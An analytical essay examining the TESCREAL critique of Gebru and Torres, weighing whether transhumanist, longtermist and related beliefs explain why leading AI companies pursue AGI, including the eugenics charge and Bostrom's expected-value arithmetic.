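# The TESCREAL critique: whether one set of beliefs has captured the leaders of AI companies

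## The seven movements and the companies accused of following them

TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym in 2023, while working on a paper that the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. They treat the seven as a single group of ideologies, the TESCREAL bundle, and argue that it explains why some of the world's richest companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, as Torres noted in a June 2023 Truthdig essay, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Others in these movements find the term too broad or too slanted to be useful, according to Religion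 News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a system able to do most intellectual work at or above human level, though the people who use the term have not agreed on a better definition. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a web guide to the 2024 paper, lists four definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, compares the machine's abilities with the mental abilities of a smart, well-educated person. The AI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel want a program with thoughts, worries and feelings of its own, which OpenAI's definition does not require. Gebru and Torres, in an abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, call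 AGI "an imagined system with more intelligence than anything we have ever seen". These differences matter to the charge because an executive who wants AGI in OpenAI's sense may want only a very profitable piece of software.

The accused companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind. Torres told Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that these three companies and Elon Musk's xAI came directly out of the TESCREAL movement, and that Meta may be an exception.

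### The movements in order of appearance

The letters in TESCREAL roughly follow the order in which the movements emerged, though modern cosmism's manifesto appeared a year after the Rationalists' website.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Transhumanists' hopes range from indefinitely long lives to new senses such as echolocation. The evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957. Huxley was also a eugenicist, and Gebru and Torres build much of their argument on this connection between transhumanism and eugenics. An organised movement appeared only in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and in 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to make transhumanism more respectable in universities.

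There is little dispute about what transhumanists want. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan, a rationalist who rejects the acronym, lists much the same hopes as Torres does. The anthropologist Abou Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, instead emphasizes what transhumanists believe about the mind and consciousness. Those beliefs help explain why the idea of copying a mind into a computer, or "uploading" it, recurs in the later movements.

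Extropianism was the first organised form of modern transhumanism. Max More and Tom Morrow founded its Extropy Institute in 1988. They used "extropy", the imagined opposite of entropy, to mean intelligence, order and the capacity to improve. Extropians were libertarians who wanted advanced technology as fast as possible, and their official reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*. Bostrom posted to their email list, and their early circle included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reappears in two of the movements below. The institute closed in 2006. Torres concedes that Extropianism is mostly defunct but keeps it in the acronym because later movements inherited its values.

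Singularitarians expect a "Singularity", a point at which technology changes too fast for people to follow, probably because an AI has begun to improve itself. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991. Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000, added that the Singularity would be good and that people should help bring it about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted that it would happen in 2045.

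In late nineteenth-century Russia, cosmism was a doctrine of settling space and resurrecting the dead. The acronym refers to the modern version, which comes from Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* of 2010, in which people merge with machines, spread to the stars and eventually re-engineer space and time. Goertzel also did much to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", although Globaia credits Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, with suggesting it.

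Rationalism, with a capital R, is an internet community, distinct from the philosophical school of Descartes and Leibniz, who held that knowledge comes from reason more than experience. The community grew up around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and its members try to reason better using probability theory and the psychology of bias. Many of them decided early that AI would determine humanity's future, and the team behind the site has described itself as "predominantly motivated by trying to cause powerful AI outcomes to be good".

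Effective altruism began as an approach to charity that uses evidence and explicit calculation to do the most good with limited resources. The Centre for Effective Altruism formed in Oxford in 2011 around the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and its first concern was global poverty. Some effective altruists recommended "earning to give", or taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. Sam Bankman-Fried did this after a conversation with MacAskill, and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Part of the movement later turned to AI, and its careers service, 80,000 Hours, now puts AI safety research and AI governance at the top of its recommended careers.

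Longtermism came out of effective altruism during the 2010s. MacAskill defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time. A much stronger version makes it *the* key priority. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill set out the strong version in a 2019 paper, where they suggested that one might judge an action without counting its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years.

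The argument for the strong version multiplies tiny probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives. In a passage that Torres quotes in the Truthdig essay, Bostrom supposes a one per cent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives, people who would exist inside computer simulations. That gives 10⁵⁰ expected lives. A project that lowered the risk of losing that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then be worth 10³⁰ expected lives. Roughly 10¹⁰ people are alive today, so by this reasoning almost no present concern could outweigh the project. The calculation works only if possible people count as much as living ones and somebody can estimate a probability that small.

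The risk in that calculation is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Torres describes it more pointedly as essentially any event that would prevent a posthuman utopia full of happy digital people. Someone who wants human beings to go on for as long as possible, much as they are now, has good reason to worry about existential risk in the ordinary sense but could be indifferent to it in Torres's sense.

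The seven movements are different kinds of things. Transhumanism is a goal, singularitarianism is largely a forecast, rationalism is a community with a method, and longtermism is an ethical thesis that a person could accept without caring about uploaded minds. This makes it harder to say who belongs to the bundle. The Truthdig essay first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the ideologies, and later as anyone with links to more than one. An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and posts on LessWrong easily meets the second definition but may well not meet the first.

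### Gebru and Torres

Gebru is an AI researcher who left Google after a controversy over a paper on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next word by training on huge quantities of internet text. In an interview with the journalist Julia Angwin, she complained that companies were racing to make these models ever larger "for no reason". In her work with Torres, she offers an explanation based on the beliefs of the people trying to build AGI. Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page on the paper she wrote with Torres, opens with the questions of how AGI became a dominant goal in the field and what drives the attempt to build it. Time's profile of Gebru presents this research as one of two tracks in her work, the other being to draw attention to the people whose role in AI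 is hidden by talk of sentient machines.

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, and a former transhumanist. They grew up in an evangelical church and left it, and have said that transhumanism then filled "a religion-shaped hole". Torres told Sirius, in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that they came across transhumanism in the mid-2000s and disliked it so much at first that their second published paper was a critique of it. By the early 2010s they were writing about AI and the future of civilisation alongside some of the movement's best-known figures. They later worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. They described their former self to Midlane as "a longtermist before the word longtermism was coined".

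Torres spent three or four months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research institute at the University of Cambridge, and left with the sense that something was wrong. They first criticised longtermism in public at the end of 2019, and now call themself an "ardent apostate".

All this makes Torres a well-informed witness, but one with a stake in the dispute. They knew these circles from within, including details such as the dog tags that members wore so that someone would freeze their bodies quickly after death. They have also said, half joking, that they started a podcast in 2025 "to destroy the TESCREAL movement". Torres's accounts of what people in these circles said or assumed carry some weight on their own, but Torres's explanations of why a company exists need support from documents and other witnesses.

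### What capture would mean, and three separate claims

Ideological capture, as the term is used here, requires three things of a company's leaders. They share a set of beliefs. Their decisions follow from those beliefs, so that people with other beliefs in the same position would have decided differently. And they resist correction, discounting both evidence against the beliefs and the interests of outsiders who would be harmed if the leaders were wrong.

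The definition is meant to make the charge testable, since each condition could turn out to be false, and to keep it from applying to everyone. Surgeons, for example, meet the first two conditions because they share a belief in germs and scrub their hands because of it. They don't meet the third, because they would change their practice if the evidence changed. The third condition is the most important for distinguishing capture from ordinary shared belief, but it is also the hardest to check from outside. When a company ignores its critics, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it does so out of fixed belief or to make money.

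The TESCREAL critique, for its part, contains three claims that its supporters and opponents often argue over as if they were one.

The *bundle claim* is that the seven movements overlap enough in ideas, people and history to count as one ideology. Torres compares them to suburbs that have sprawled into each other until no clear borders remain.

The *origin claim* is that the leading AI companies were founded because of that ideology. Torres has made weaker and stronger versions of this claim. In 2023 Torres called the ideologies "a central reason" why companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing AGI, and held longtermists partly responsible for the founding of both. Two years later Torres told Midlane that the AI companies came into existence "almost entirely because of these utopian ideologies". In *TESCREAL*, an entry for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*, Torres writes that the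 race for AGI emerged to fulfil a "cosmic mission". The 2023 version could still be true if some founders also wanted to get rich or to do interesting science. The later versions are much harder to reconcile with those motives.

The *steering claim* is that the ideology shapes what those companies decide now. According to the encyclopedia entry, the techno-utopian ideologies launched the race and have "sustained" and "accelerated" it since the companies were founded. Torres gives money a larger role here, writing in the 2023 essay that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive" and that the bundle is the other part of the explanation.

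One of the three claims can be true of a laboratory while another is false. Suppose two longtermists start a laboratory because they expect AGI and want it to be safe, and later sell it to a telephone company whose managers have never heard of longtermism and choose projects by revenue. The origin claim is true of this laboratory, but the steering claim is false. Suppose instead that the telephone company starts the laboratory to automate its call centres, then hires a longtermist chief scientist who holds back a profitable model for fear of human extinction. In that case the steering claim is true and the origin claim is false.

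The bundle claim could be true and the origin claim false, if the seven movements were really one creed but the laboratory's founders wanted only money. Or the founders might be sincere longtermists who find cosmism ridiculous and have no connection to the Extropians. If most longtermists were like them, the bundle claim would be false, but longtermism would still have led to the laboratory's founding. Critics would then have to narrow the origin claim to longtermism alone, though it would still be a serious charge.

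## What Gebru and Torres argue

At a live event in July 2023, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres recalled how they came to use the acronym. Gebru had wanted to write about eugenics and asked Torres to help her trace how eugenic thinking influenced the pursuit of AGI. As they drafted, they kept having to explain people's backgrounds. To introduce Bostrom, for example, they had to say that he was a transhumanist and former Extropian who expected a singularity, worked closely with Goertzel, had ties to Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Other people in the draft needed similar lists, so Torres proposed an acronym. TESCREAL began as shorthand, and the later claim that the seven movements form a single ideology needs separate evidence.

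Gebru and Torres used writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting about projects and money, and scholarship on the history of eugenics and transhumanism. Such material can show what prominent people wrote, whom they knew and who paid them. It reveals much less about the thousands of employees who have never written about posthumans. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that not everyone working towards AGI holds these views.

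*First Monday* published the paper in a special issue on AI and power. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, said that they had gathered papers that were having trouble getting published, and that the contributors reviewed each other's work. Earlier reviewers had found some of these papers too negative or too quick to generalise about people, which Metcalf thought was unfair. Reviewers who share a paper's outlook are less likely to challenge its weak points, so publication alone should not count for much in the argument's favour.

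### Why build a machine that nobody can test?

In their 2024 DAIR paper, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can design adequate tests for AGI, because it has no defined set of uses. An engineer who knows what load and weather a bridge must withstand can work out which tests it has to pass. A company that makes software to find tumours on scans can collect scans from the hospitals that will use it, count the tumours it misses and warn doctors where it fails. But the builders of AGI disagree about what it is, and most of them promise that it will do nearly anything. Gebru and Torres extend the point to today's chatbots, which they call "unscoped and thus unsafe".

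Gebru and Torres are right that nobody can certify a system as safe for every purpose. But testers can check for a particular danger, such as whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon, without knowing all of the system's uses. Most of the frameworks that frontier developers have published for such dangers cover the same few: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI. In *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI research treats anti-Black racism, Silva (2026) points out that most of these frameworks have no threshold for racial discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do. Gebru and Torres therefore have good reason to ask who chooses which dangers to test for.

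Gebru and Torres then ask why so many people treat AGI as an obvious goal if nobody can show that it is safe. They answer that the people who set the goal took their values from the TESCREAL bundle, and that those values came from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

This step in the argument doesn't rule out profit as the motive. A product can be vaguely defined, untested and dangerous and still be worth a great deal of money. Software that does almost any job could be sold to almost every employer, and a company could pursue it for that reason alone. Ideology is needed to explain the pursuit only if profit doesn't fully explain it.

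Torres has given different accounts of how much profit drives AI companies. In the June 2023 Truthdig essay, Torres called the profit motive "only part of the picture" and the TESCREAL bundle "no less integral", which makes the two roughly equal. In May 2024 Torres told Hendrix that profit was half of the picture, "or maybe it's less than half". Torres called the AI companies an anomaly because profit was enough to explain what most companies do, including oil companies. In 2025 Torres told Midlane that the AI companies existed "almost entirely" because of utopian ideologies. The summary of Torres's encyclopedia entry attributes the AI race to a cosmic mission and doesn't mention profit.

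Some of these statements can be reconciled if profit and ideology explain different events. In the interview with Hendrix, Torres said that Google, Microsoft and Amazon put in billions because they expected to make billions, while the founders acted on beliefs about superintelligence. But the 2023 essay offers both as explanations of the same push to build AGI, and the encyclopedia entry credits the ideologies with sustaining the race as well as starting it. The later versions also need more evidence than the first. Torres can support the claim that belief mattered as much as money by pointing to founders who believed, but the claim that money hardly mattered at the start requires evidence that the founders would have gone ahead without the prospect of making any.

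Torres also told Hendrix that hardly anyone would be discussing AGI today if the bundle had never existed. But the ambition is older than the bundle. In 1955, more than three decades before More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer research project on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Gebru partly anticipates this reply, noting that other writers have found eugenic undertones in AI as far back as McCarthy. Even so, organised transhumanism cannot explain why researchers first wanted thinking machines, though it might explain why some of them decided around 2010 that the time had come to build them and found rich people who agreed.

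### The grounds for a single bundle

Gebru and Torres give several reasons for treating the seven movements as one. They argue that the movements descend from eugenics, that the same people and communities recur across them, and that their members look forward to a posthuman future in space and believe they are saving the world. The DAIR paper adds that the bundle has great influence among technology billionaires. That influence is a reason to care about the bundle, but it doesn't show that the movements belong together, because seven unrelated movements could all have wealthy supporters.

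The movements clearly share members. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years, and Gebru says that members of the different movements all go to the same conferences. This overlap may reflect a shared creed or only a social network. Stronger evidence is that ideas have passed from one movement to the next. Torres told the Truthdig audience that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms and a year later widened the definition to include explicitly utilitarian considerations about the total amount of happiness. The concept is now central to longtermism, so even longtermists who don't want to live forever have inherited part of their vocabulary from transhumanism.

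The posthuman future fits the first four movements best. Torres regards Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on transhumanism, which would explain why they agree about where humanity should go. At the event, Gebru said that the other movements do not have to be transhumanist, and suggested that all seven share the habit of maximising some quantity. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but added that a person could be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

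If both are right, neither the posthuman future nor utilitarianism is something that every member must accept. The movements would then have overlapping similarities, with some sharing one trait and others another. Categories like this are legitimate, and historians often use them (Romanticism is one). But membership in such a category does not show that a person holds a particular belief, so one cannot conclude that an effective altruist wants to fill the galaxy with digital minds.

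*The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) proposes a tighter connection. Torres writes that effective altruism in Silicon Valley means longtermism, and that longtermism is libertarian transhumanism plus expansion into space, built on utilitarian foundations. This is clearer than the image of suburban sprawl and easier to check. But it does not match MacAskill's definition, by which a longtermist only has to think that influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. Someone who works on nuclear waste storage could hold that view and reject libertarianism, transhumanism and space settlement. Torres might reply that such people are rare in Silicon Valley, but that would be an empirical claim about the longtermists there, and supporting it would require counting them.

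Some people in the seven movements have written about how to save the world. Luke Muehlhauser, who used to work with Yudkowsky, wrote that the job fell to "mathematicians, computer scientists, and philosophers" rather than caped crusaders. MacAskill advised people who wanted to save the world to work on Wall Street. But missionaries, revolutionaries and climate campaigners have also thought that they were saving the world, so this belief does little to distinguish the seven movements. It matters more because of what people with such a mission may be willing to overlook.

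The 2023 essay defines a "TESCREAList" in two ways, and the choice makes a large difference to how much two TESCREALists must have in common. The stricter definition requires endorsing "most" of the bundle. If that means at least four of its seven parts, any two people who qualify must share at least one. The looser definition requires only links to more than one part, so two people who qualify may share none. One could be a transhumanist and cosmist who hopes to redesign space and time, and the other an effective altruist and Rationalist who buys mosquito nets. Being "linked to" a movement is also much easier than endorsing it, since a donation or a conference talk might be enough.

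Many people in the AI industry count as TESCREALists under the looser definition, but we learn more about a person's beliefs if they meet the stricter one. An argument is invalid if it uses the looser definition to identify TESCREALists and then attributes to them beliefs that only the stricter one requires. In Truthdig, Torres describes the bundle as a single entity with a shared vision, then a few lines later gives the looser definition, followed directly by a list of examples that includes Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Musk and Altman. The stricter definition is also problematic because, if three of the other six movements are versions of transhumanism, an enthusiastic transhumanist can qualify for four of the seven letters with little more than one belief.

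The people grouped under the TESCREAL label also disagree with each other. Some want to stop AGI and others want it as soon as possible, and Brennan doubts that a label covering them all is very informative.

### The eugenic ancestry

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human stock. Francis Galton founded the movement in the late nineteenth century. Its followers wanted people with supposedly good traits to have more children (positive eugenics) and people with supposedly bad traits to have fewer (negative eugenics). American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000.

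Gebru and Torres call this the first wave, which in their account had faded by the 1970s. A second wave followed once genetic engineering and other new technologies raised the possibility of improving people within a single generation. Torres said at the Truthdig event that the waves differ mainly in method. First-wave eugenicists tried to change how common a trait was by influencing who had children, which takes many generations, while second-wave eugenicists would change the embryo or the adult directly.

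Julian Huxley connects eugenics and transhumanism. In his 1957 essay on transhumanism he wrote that "the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself", and from 1959 to 1962 he was president of the British Eugenics Society. Globaia's digest of the paper dates the development of transhumanism to this presidency, which cannot be quite right, since the essay came two years earlier, but the connection does not depend on the dates. Huxley went on promoting eugenics after the Second World War, according to Seen & Unseen, a magazine whose view is that the charge against transhumanism still holds. Torres describes the step from eugenics to transhumanism as natural, because if selective breeding could produce the best possible humans, there seemed no reason to stop at humans.

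Gebru found the link to AGI more direct than she had expected. She knew little about cosmism until she read the first book on AGI, a 2007 volume that Goertzel had worked on, and then his later manifesto. She concluded that he wanted AGI to create beings that would no longer be human, which she saw as the old eugenic project in a new form.

The rest of the case concerns attitudes. Globaia reports that Gebru and Torres cite messages from 1996 in which leading figures on the Extropians' email list ranked races by "intelligence", while other members worried that the press would call transhumanists racists or neo-Nazis. One of the racist messages, sent by Bostrom, contained a racial slur and the claim that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". Torres found the email, and in January 2023 Bostrom published an apology. Torres says he apologised for the slur but did not withdraw the claim about race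 and intelligence. Bostrom went somewhat further, repudiating the whole email and writing that it did not represent his views, then or now. But he left it to others to debate whether genes play any part in differences between groups. He later complained on his website of "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" that distracted him from what was important, and Torres takes the mosquitoes to be the people who had objected to the email.

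Bostrom also wrote about fertility in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually gifted people would have more children and that humanity would evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species, *homo philoprogenitus*. Torres quotes this in the Truthdig essay as evidence that eugenic fears survive in the bundle. But Bostrom went on to note that IQ scores had been rising for a century, and that human genetic evolution is so slow that other developments would make the matter irrelevant first. He took the eugenicists' worry seriously enough to list it beside nuclear war, but did not think it called for action.

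A more recent example comes from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, who reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a system for scoring members of the community. It was called PELTIV, for "potential expected long-term instrumental value". Members would earn points for IQ only if it was above 120, and would lose points if it was 100, the average. Work on AI safety raised the score, and work on poverty or climate change lowered it. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence that made claims about race. Torres also mentions the philosopher Peter Singer, an inspiration to effective altruists, who in the 1980s defended infanticide for some disabled newborns.

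### What the ancestry proves

An idea is not eugenic just because a eugenicist developed or promoted it. Galton also developed statistical correlation, partly to study heredity, but researchers who use it to test hiring software for bias are not doing eugenics. Huxley was the first director-general of UNESCO and a founding member of the World Wildlife Fund, but few people would call protecting pandas eugenic because of his involvement.

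Transhumanism's origins are more useful as a reason to check whether its current members still rank people by a single measure of intelligence, treat a low ranking as a lesser claim to consideration, or worry about who is having children. The PELTIV score is good evidence on the first point, because an organisation tried it out in the 2010s or later and a former insider described it. Bostrom's email is good evidence about Bostrom and his mailing list in 1996. Neither shows how common such attitudes are among the people who build AI systems now. Gebru and Torres write that discriminatory attitudes are "pervasive" in the community, but a collection of damaging quotations cannot establish that, since any community of many thousands that writes constantly online will produce some. A survey could establish it, as could a count of how often members object when others say such things.

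Transhumanists usually answer the charge of eugenics by pointing to choice. Eugenicists used the state to decide who might have children, whereas transhumanists want individuals to decide what to do with their own bodies and, more contentiously, with their embryos. This position is usually called "liberal eugenics", a term also used by supporters such as the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who made it the title of his 2004 book defending enhancement. Torres thinks a liberal programme would be illiberal in practice. Competition is the most likely cause. If employers and universities come to prefer people with enhanced memories, parents who refuse the treatment will be choosing a worse life for their child, and their freedom to refuse will mean less every year.

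The appeal to choice does answer the most serious part of the charge, because forced sterilisation was the eugenicists' great crime and a movement that forbids it differs from theirs in the way that matters most to its possible victims. But positive eugenics often relied on encouragement and prizes, so a programme can be voluntary and still belong to the eugenic tradition. Many disabled people also object that someone has decided which lives are worth improving upon, and making the methods voluntary does not resolve that objection. Some of the bundle's own ideas do not fit the liberal account either. Concern about "dysgenic pressures" is about the average of a population rather than individual choices. According to Truthdig, some transhumanists have imagined putting "morality-boosting" chemicals in the public water supply, where people could not refuse them.

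AGI fits the eugenic model less well. Building a machine does not change anybody's genes or stop anybody from having children. The comparison has some force for Goertzel, who hopes that superior beings will succeed us, but much less for a company that wants software to do accounts. Gebru and Torres can fairly say that eugenics and the pursuit of AGI both value "intelligence" above nearly everything else and leave it poorly defined. That resemblance is worth criticising, but building AGI isn't the same as breeding people, and the word "eugenics" tends to obscure the difference.

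### Bostrom's arithmetic

The calculation about future lives comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, which contains a modest version and an extravagant one. In the modest version, which involves no spaceships or digital minds, he supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. At roughly a hundred years per life, that makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10², or 10¹⁶ lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then save 10⁸ (100 million) lives in expectation.

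The extravagant version is the one that Torres quotes, with its 10⁵² digital lives, one per cent chance and tiny reduction in risk:

10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ expected lives.

Bostrom, however, writes that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 10²⁰, lives. This figure is too small by a factor of ten billion. One reader noticed the discrepancy in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a thread on a forum for effective altruists, and another confirmed it. Torres repeats Bostrom's wording in the Truthdig essay without correcting it.

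The mistake makes no difference to the argument, because either number is far greater than the number of people alive. With 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, a project would outweigh everyone now living if it lowered the risk by just 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can measure a change in probability that small, or tell it apart from an equal change in the wrong direction. A grant to an AI safety institute might lower the risk of extinction by 10⁻²⁰, or it might raise it by the same amount by making AGI seem more exciting. In the calculation, the first outcome would be worth 10³⁰ lives and the second minus 10³⁰, so the decision depends on judging which is more likely, and the calculation doesn't help with that.

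The total also depends on humanity becoming much safer than it is. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If every later century were equally dangerous, humanity could expect to survive only five more centuries, since (1 − 1/6) ÷ 1/6 = 5. With about 10¹⁰ people in each century, getting through the present one would be worth 6 × 10¹⁰ lives, counting this century and the five expected after it. Reducing this century's risk by 10⁻²⁰ would then be worth 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ lives, less than a billionth of one person. Longtermists reply that the danger will fall once humanity has better defences or has spread to other planets. They may be right, but then the astronomical numbers depend on forecasts of both lasting safety and enormous populations.

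Critics fear what such calculations could justify. Torres gave the Truthdig audience three reasons for leaving longtermism: they had begun to read scholars who were not white men, they had found the arguments in population ethics weaker than they had hoped, and they had studied utopian movements that turned violent. Many of those movements combined a vision of a perfect future with broadly utilitarian reasoning about how to reach it. If the goal is worth 10³⁰ lives, almost any means of reaching it could seem justified. Bostrom has called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they did not alter humanity's long-term fate. Torres objects that people who take this view will neglect or harm those alive today.

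Torres's main example is Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to bomb data centres to stop AGI, even at some risk of nuclear war. He has also said that enough people would need to survive for there to be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". The second remark does sound like reasoning from the number of future lives. But his willingness to risk war doesn't require such reasoning, and depends more on how likely he thinks disaster is. He believes that AGI built under present conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and anyone who believed that would accept great dangers to prevent it for the sake of the eight billion people alive now.

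Defenders of this kind of reasoning limit it in several ways. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead makes it depend on four ethical claims: that it matters that people exist in the future, that extra periods of flourishing do not count for less and less, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value even in a one-off gamble with a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Beckstead accepts all four and infers that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority. A reader who rejects any of them need not accept that conclusion. Many will want to reject the claim about gambles, since most people would not hand over their savings to a stranger who offered a one-in-a-trillion chance of unlimited wealth.

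Greaves puts the point more cautiously than Bostrom in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She writes that tiny reductions in risk "could plausibly score very highly", and that if they do, the risks should plausibly be one of our top priorities. She and MacAskill have looked for cases that do not depend on minuscule probabilities. They estimate, for example, that early efforts to detect dangerous asteroids had an expected cost of fourteen cents per life saved. Bostrom calls his maxim, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, at best a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends. Ord warns readers of *The Precipice* against breaking ordinary moral rules for the sake of the cause.

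These limits are sincere, and they answer the accusation that longtermists must approve of atrocities, but they don't change the estimates of how many future lives are at stake. A person who values a project at 10³⁰ lives and also accepts a rule against lying has to explain why the rule should take priority, and people tend to break rules of thumb when the stakes are high enough. Knowing how often longtermists have done so requires evidence about their conduct, which philosophy papers don't provide.

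### Present harm and the language of safety

Finally, in the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres write that the movement to build AGI produces systems that "harm marginalized groups and centralize power" while its members speak of safety and of benefiting humanity. The DAIR paper describes how this happens. Systems without a defined purpose need training datasets too large for their makers to document or understand. They also consume a great deal of energy, and poorer communities suffer much of the environmental damage. Companies that describe a product as if it were a person draw attention away from their own responsibility for what it does. A company can also call itself a safety organisation while building AGI, by presenting AGI as a danger to be managed.

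Gebru told the Truthdig audience about a *Wall Street Journal* report on Kenyan workers who had filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT. One worker said five months of the work had affected him so badly that he lost his family. During the same period, OpenAI's leaders were writing about the coming utopia. Gebru thinks the ideology suits billionaires because it doesn't require them to give up their wealth to people alive today. In her view, billionaires who accept it can believe that their money and intellect are needed to save humanity, and that a complaint of racial discrimination in a factory is minor by comparison.

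Companies with no interest in posthumans, including social media firms, have outsourced traumatic work to poor countries for years, so the harm to workers does not depend on the ideology. To connect the two, Gebru and Torres need to show that believers in the TESCREAL bundle tolerate more of this harm than other managers would, or that talk of extinction makes regulators tolerate more of it. The second claim is easier to investigate, and there is some evidence about how such talk has affected research.

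Silva, who accepts Gebru and Torres's account of where AI safety came from, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of accepted papers to 6.4 per cent and overtook research on AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and it was not a central topic in any of them.

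The growth is striking, but the figures on race partly reflect how Silva defined the categories. The models had to put each paper in exactly one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while the definition of safety did not, so a paper mainly about racial discrimination would almost automatically count as ethics. Silva chose the definition of safety because institutions already use it, so the result does show that their definition excludes racism. Showing that safety research has replaced work on racism would require further evidence that the same researchers or money would otherwise have gone to that work.

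Gebru and Torres would rather have engineers build systems with a defined purpose and test them for it. Burrell gave Hendrix the example of a tool that only diagnoses disease. She said people who want such tools need not offer a grand vision of the future to rival the transhumanists', and she declined to debate on those terms. Another advantage of the proposal is that people can support it without accepting any claims about the bundle. For example, a regulator could require a company to say what its product is for without knowing anything about cosmism.

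## Whether opposed camps share one ideology

Torres counts both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen as TESCREALists, although the two disagree about whether AI research should continue. Yudkowsky believes that nobody yet knows how to build an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, so he wants the research to stop indefinitely. Andreessen expects AI to be the most beneficial invention in history, and he holds people who call for delay responsible for the deaths of the hungry and sick it could have helped. Proponents of the bundle claim have to explain how an ideology that supposedly made its followers want AGI could lead them to opposite conclusions about building it.

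Andreessen's side has its own movement, effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose members want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn't charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* describes it as a backlash whose members see effective altruism as "the second coming of Ted Kaczynski", the mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

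Andreessen may have been sincere when he called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, or he may have adopted the label to make fun of Gebru and Torres, as people often do with insults. Even if he was sincere, his profile is evidence only of his own beliefs, not those of Yudkowsky or the effective altruists.

### What Yudkowsky and Andreessen agree on

Brennan, a critic of the acronym, writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that the two men share four assumptions despite their quarrel. Both think that human minds are not special, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that will do most to shape it, and that minds descended from ours can and should spread across the stars.

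Brennan compares the two camps with Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who listened to both parties would notice that they agree on choosing leaders by voting, on the right to criticise those leaders, and on applying the same laws to everyone. These are the principles of liberal democracy, and the parties rarely argue about them. Similarly, people in Silicon Valley who talk mostly to each other can forget that outsiders find their assumptions controversial. Brennan therefore thinks the TESCREAL concept is useful for explaining these conversations to people who have never heard of transhumanism.

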